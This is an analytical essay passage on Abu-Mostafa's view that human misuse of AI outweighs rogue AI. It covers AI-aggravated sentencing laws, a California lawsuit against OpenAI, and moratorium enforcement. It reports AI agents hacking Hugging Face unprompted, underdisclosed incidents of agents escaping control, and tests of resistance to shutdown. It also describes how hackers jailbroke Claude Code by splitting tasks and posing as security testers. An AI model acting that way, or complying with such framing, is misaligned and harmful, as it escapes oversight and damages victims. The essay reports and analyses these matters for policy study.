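All three support regulation and international cooperation. In his Q&A, Abu-Mostafa calls for rules that prevent misuse without holding back innovation, and Hinton similarly compares regulation to a car's steering wheel rather than its brakes. Hinton wants independent evaluators to test models. Bengio goes further and wants governments to license the most advanced AI, developers to show independent experts that a system is safe to train as well as to release, and companies to carry liability insurance.

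Their disagreement would affect what evaluators test for. All three men have reason to want a test of whether a model will help someone make a deadly virus, but a test of whether it will resist being switched off is worth running only if Hinton and Bengio might be right about rogue AI.

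## Is human misuse the main danger, and would his remedies reduce it?

Abu-Mostafa is probably right that people misusing AI do more harm today than rogue AI does, although nobody keeps a reliable count of either. Harsher criminal sentences, his most specific remedy, would address only some of the misuse he describes. His case against a moratorium is strong against a voluntary pause but much weaker against one that governments agree on and can verify.

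### The misuse he has in mind

In the two Caltech Science Exchange pieces, Abu-Mostafa's examples of misuse are autonomous weapons, surveillance, misinformation and hacking. Someone could agree that misuse is the more immediate concern and still think rogue AI will be the larger danger in twenty years.

Governments do much of what is on this list. The Caltech Science Exchange explainer describes how facial recognition has been used to profile ethnic groups and target political dissidents, and how militaries have used AI to make weapons deadlier. Governments that do such things are often acting within their own laws, or can change them. Much misinformation is also legal. Criminal law is more useful against hacking and fraud.

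"Hacking on steroids" has turned out to be a fair description. In *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), Anthropic reported that a group it believes was sponsored by the Chinese state used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, to target about 30 companies and government agencies, and broke into a few of them. The hackers split the attack into innocent-looking steps and told the model it was doing security tests for a legitimate firm. Anthropic estimates that the AI did 80% to 90% of the work, with people stepping in for a handful of decisions in each attack.

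People chose the targets, so this was misuse in Abu-Mostafa's sense. But the attack depended on an AI that could carry out a long series of actions with little supervision. OpenAI's agents needed the same ability to break into Hugging Face, so better agents increase the danger from both misuse and rogue AI.

Biology isn't among his examples, although it may be where misuse could kill the most people. Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, ran a randomised trial with 153 novices in a real laboratory. Help from mid-2025 models made no significant difference to whether the novices completed a core set of tasks. A trial of that size could miss a modest benefit, and it can't show how much AI would help a trained biologist. Models have also improved a lot since then. Still, it makes sense that AI would help hackers more, because hacking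 happens entirely on computers and AI can do the work itself, while a novice in a laboratory still has to handle the cells.

Some harm from AI is neither misuse nor rogue behaviour. Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, reports that lawsuits by at least eight other states allege that ChatGPT harmed ordinary users, for example by giving dangerous medical advice and encouraging paranoia. OpenAI says it has built in protections for children and will keep improving the model. If the states are right, Abu-Mostafa's choice between bad people and bad machines leaves out many victims who were just using a product.

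### Heavier sentences for crimes that use AI

Abu-Mostafa proposes making the use of AI in a crime an aggravating circumstance, meaning one that increases the penalty. He compares using AI to carrying a gun, which may be legal but brings a robber a much heavier sentence because it adds a threat to the victim's life. He wants the measure to slow "the explosion of AI-related crimes" until lawmakers work out more specific laws.

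US prosecutors adopted a similar policy nine months after his lecture. Lisa Monaco, then second in command at the Justice Department, made the same comparison with guns, without mentioning him, in a speech at Oxford in February 2024, *Deputy Attorney General Lisa O. Monaco Delivers Remarks*. She promised that prosecutors would seek stiffer sentences, where they could, for offences "made significantly more dangerous by the misuse of AI," and that the department would ask for changes to the existing sentencing rules if they fell short.

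A month later, in *Deputy Attorney General Lisa Monaco Delivers Keynote Remarks*, Monaco said the policy would apply to white-collar crime only if someone had deliberately misused AI to make the crime significantly more serious. It would cover companies as well as individuals. The policy governed what prosecutors would request, and judges did not have to agree. JD Supra, a site for lawyers' commentary, pointed out that the Oxford speech gave little guidance on how the policy would work. Monaco left office in January 2025, and the department now keeps both speeches in an archive with a warning that they may be out of date.

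Italy has gone further and changed its criminal code. Law 132 of September 2025, as printed in the Gazzetta Ufficiale, Italy's official journal, adds an aggravating circumstance for crimes that someone commits by means of AI. Using AI is not enough by itself. One of these conditions must also hold:

- The AI was an "insidious means", because of what it is or how the offender used it.
- Its use made it harder for the authorities or the victim to defend against the crime.
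- Its use made the consequences worse.

Under the code's general rule, an aggravating circumstance of this kind adds up to a third to the sentence.

For a few offences, the Italian law drops these conditions and sets a separate penalty for any use of AI. Using AI to deceive people so that they don't exercise their political rights, for instance, carries two to six years in prison. Lawmakers seem to have made a mistake with market manipulation, setting a penalty of two to seven years when AI is used, even though the ordinary penalty was already two to twelve.

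Peru came closest to what Abu-Mostafa suggested. Under the Congreso de la República's *Ley 32314* (2025), any use of AI to carry out a crime counts as an aggravating circumstance. For computer crimes, judges can impose sentences up to a third above the normal maximum. Fraud that uses AI to imitate someone's voice or image, and costs the victim money, carries four to eight years in prison.

The differences between these rules show up in three invented cases. The table takes Abu-Mostafa's proposal and the Peruvian law literally.

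| Case | Abu-Mostafa's proposal | US policy of 2024 | Italy | Peru |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A fraudster clones a voice to get money from the speaker's mother | Heavier penalty | Probably heavier | Probably heavier | Heavier penalty |
| A burglar uses AI only to correct the spelling in a message to an accomplice | Heavier penalty | Probably no change | Probably no change | Heavier penalty |
| An AI agent hacks a company and no person told it to | Does not apply | Does not apply | Does not apply | Does not apply |

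The voice-cloning case fits the comparison with a gun. The mother would normally realise that a stranger was calling, but voice cloning removes that protection, so the crime is worse than an ordinary lie.

Using a spelling tool did not make the burglar's crime worse. A gun makes any robbery more dangerous, even if nobody fires it, but AI is now part of ordinary phones and word processors. If every use counts, the extra penalty will eventually apply to almost every crime that involves writing and no longer single out the dangerous ones. The Italian conditions mostly avoid this problem but leave some hard cases. For example, bad spelling used to help people recognise scam emails, so a scammer who corrects it with AI has arguably made it harder for victims to defend themselves.

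Even a well-drafted version might not prevent much crime. *Deterrence in the Twenty-First Century* (Nagin, 2013), a review of the research, found that the likelihood of getting caught deters people much more than the length of an already long sentence. Someone in another country who clones voices may reasonably expect never to stand trial, and the hackers in Anthropic's report apparently had government backing. Heavier sentences may still be fairer to victims, which is a reason to have them even if they deter few people.

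The alternative is to make misuse harder. Anderljung and Hazell (2023), in *Protecting Society from AI Misuse*, argue for restricting some capabilities, for example by controlling who can use certain kinds of model. This could stop a foreign hacker whom no court can reach, but it would also hinder honest users, such as security researchers who need the same hacking tools to find and fix flaws. Abu-Mostafa doesn't discuss limits on access in the Q&A.

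### When there is no criminal

An aggravating circumstance needs a crime and someone to convict, and nobody deliberately set OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face.

California has taken a different route by suing OpenAI over the attack. Its attorney general, Rob Bonta, filed the civil lawsuit on 16 November 2026. According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), the state relies on its Unfair Competition Law, which bans unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and on public nuisance law, which protects rights shared by a whole community. Bonta argues that OpenAI ignored warning signs, monitored its experiments poorly and misled the public about safety. He also alleges that OpenAI had publicly disclosed only 27 incidents in which it lost control of agents, but admitted to investigators that there were more than 80. Huo (2026) reports in *California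 sues OpenAI over hacking risks* that Bonta considers the attack "entirely foreseeable."

On this approach, the court will look at what the company did, whether or not the agents had intentions, so someone who agrees with Abu-Mostafa that AI has no desires could still support the lawsuit. OpenAI replies that it has since strengthened its safeguards and that California is singling it out over a problem every major AI laboratory has identified. No court has ruled yet.

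The fines might not deter OpenAI. California is asking for $2,500 for each violation by each of two defendants. If the court counted one violation per alleged incident, the total would be about $400,000 (80 incidents × 2 defendants × $2,500), which is trivial for OpenAI. The court could count violations differently and reach a much larger sum. The state also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the alleged violations, and wants orders forcing it to change its practices, which could matter far more.

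Italy may add criminal penalties. Rinaldini (2026), in *Intelligenza artificiale*, describes an offence that the cabinet approved in August 2026 but had not yet published in the official journal when she wrote. It would punish people who develop, sell or professionally use a "high-risk" AI system without the necessary safety measures or human oversight, if this puts people in real danger. The penalty would be one to five years in prison, or two to eight if the danger is to public safety or national security. Gross negligence would be enough for a conviction, though with a shorter sentence.

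The offence might still miss a case like Hugging Face, because an experimental agent in a hacking test probably doesn't count as "high-risk". That category comes from the EU's AI Act and depends mainly on what a system is for, such as screening job applicants or running critical infrastructure. Rinaldini also worries that courts could stretch gross negligence to punish developers for harm that even a careful person could not have predicted, which is a real risk with systems whose behaviour surprises their own makers.

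### Who would obey a moratorium?

Abu-Mostafa objects to a moratorium because "the good guys will abide by it and the bad guys will not." He argues that the bad guys would get a head start and the world would lose the responsible researchers whose work counters misuse.

He was speaking two months after the Future of Life Institute published its open letter, *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023). Its signatories included Bengio, Hopfield and the entrepreneur Elon Musk. The letter proposed a pause only on systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, rather than on all AI development. To guard against cheating, the pause would cover all the key developers and be open to checking, and governments would impose a moratorium if the companies didn't act quickly. Abu-Mostafa doesn't mention the letter in the Q&A, and the ban he argues against there is broader and less enforceable than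 the one it proposed.

His prediction about volunteers was right, though. The leading laboratories carried on, and Musk announced his AI company, xAI, less than four months after signing. Hinton, who did not sign, told CNN that May that if people in America stopped, people in China would not. Abu-Mostafa's argument is similar, although he is far less worried about rogue AI than Hinton is.

The argument is weaker if the bad guys are ordinary criminals. A fraudster uses a model that a company has already built rather than training a leading one. If the companies stopped training better models, the fraudster would keep their current tools but wouldn't get better ones from those companies. Only those able to train leading models themselves could gain a head start, and they are mostly large companies and governments.

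There are few of them because training takes a huge number of specialised chips. In *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), Sastry, Heim and colleagues argue that this makes computing power unusually easy to regulate. Large data centres are hard to hide, officials can count chips, and only a few companies can make the most advanced ones. A government can therefore deny chips to anyone who breaks the rules, which it can't do with ideas or software.

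Governments could also check on one another. Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, proposes chips that occasionally save a copy of the weights of the network they are training. Inspectors could compare these copies with the developer's records to find out whether anyone had run a forbidden training job. Rival states would have to agree to this by treaty and let inspectors in, so it would not help a country that paused alone.

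Abu-Mostafa's own argument against fears of rogue AI supports these replies. He says AI depends on large resources, and if he is right, a secret project is also hard to run. He can still doubt that governments would reach an agreement, but his claim about resources makes it hard for him to hold that anybody with bad intentions could carry on unnoticed.

The strongest evidence on his side comes from open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. The best of them trail the leading closed models by months rather than years. If the gap were three months and only the leading companies paused for six, rivals who kept up their pace would catch up halfway through the pause and be about three months ahead by its end.

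That calculation may be exaggerated, because followers can copy methods from the leaders and might slow down if they had nobody to copy. The companies that train open-weight models also need large data centres, so a treaty could cover them if China joined. But no treaty can recall a model that people have already downloaded. Better algorithms also keep reducing the computing power needed for a given level of ability, so inspectors would have to look for smaller and smaller projects.

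Abu-Mostafa says in the Q&A that AI develops too fast for policymakers to keep up and that its uses are too varied for one set of rules. He adds that countries will have to cooperate on regulation because people build AI all over the world. He also wants countries to cooperate on research, as scientists did on LIGO, the project that detected gravitational waves, so that a "handful of entities" does not decide the future of AI. These two aims can conflict, because if more people can build powerful AI, regulators have more people to watch.

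His objection to a moratorium, that bad guys would ignore it, also applies to much of the regulation he supports. Countries keep laws against robbery even though robbers break them. A moratorium differs in one way, because people who obey it fall behind those who cheat, while people lose little by obeying robbery laws. This disadvantage is a good reason to insist on inspections before agreeing to a pause, but a much weaker reason to rule one out, especially for him, since he already thinks countries can cooperate on AI.
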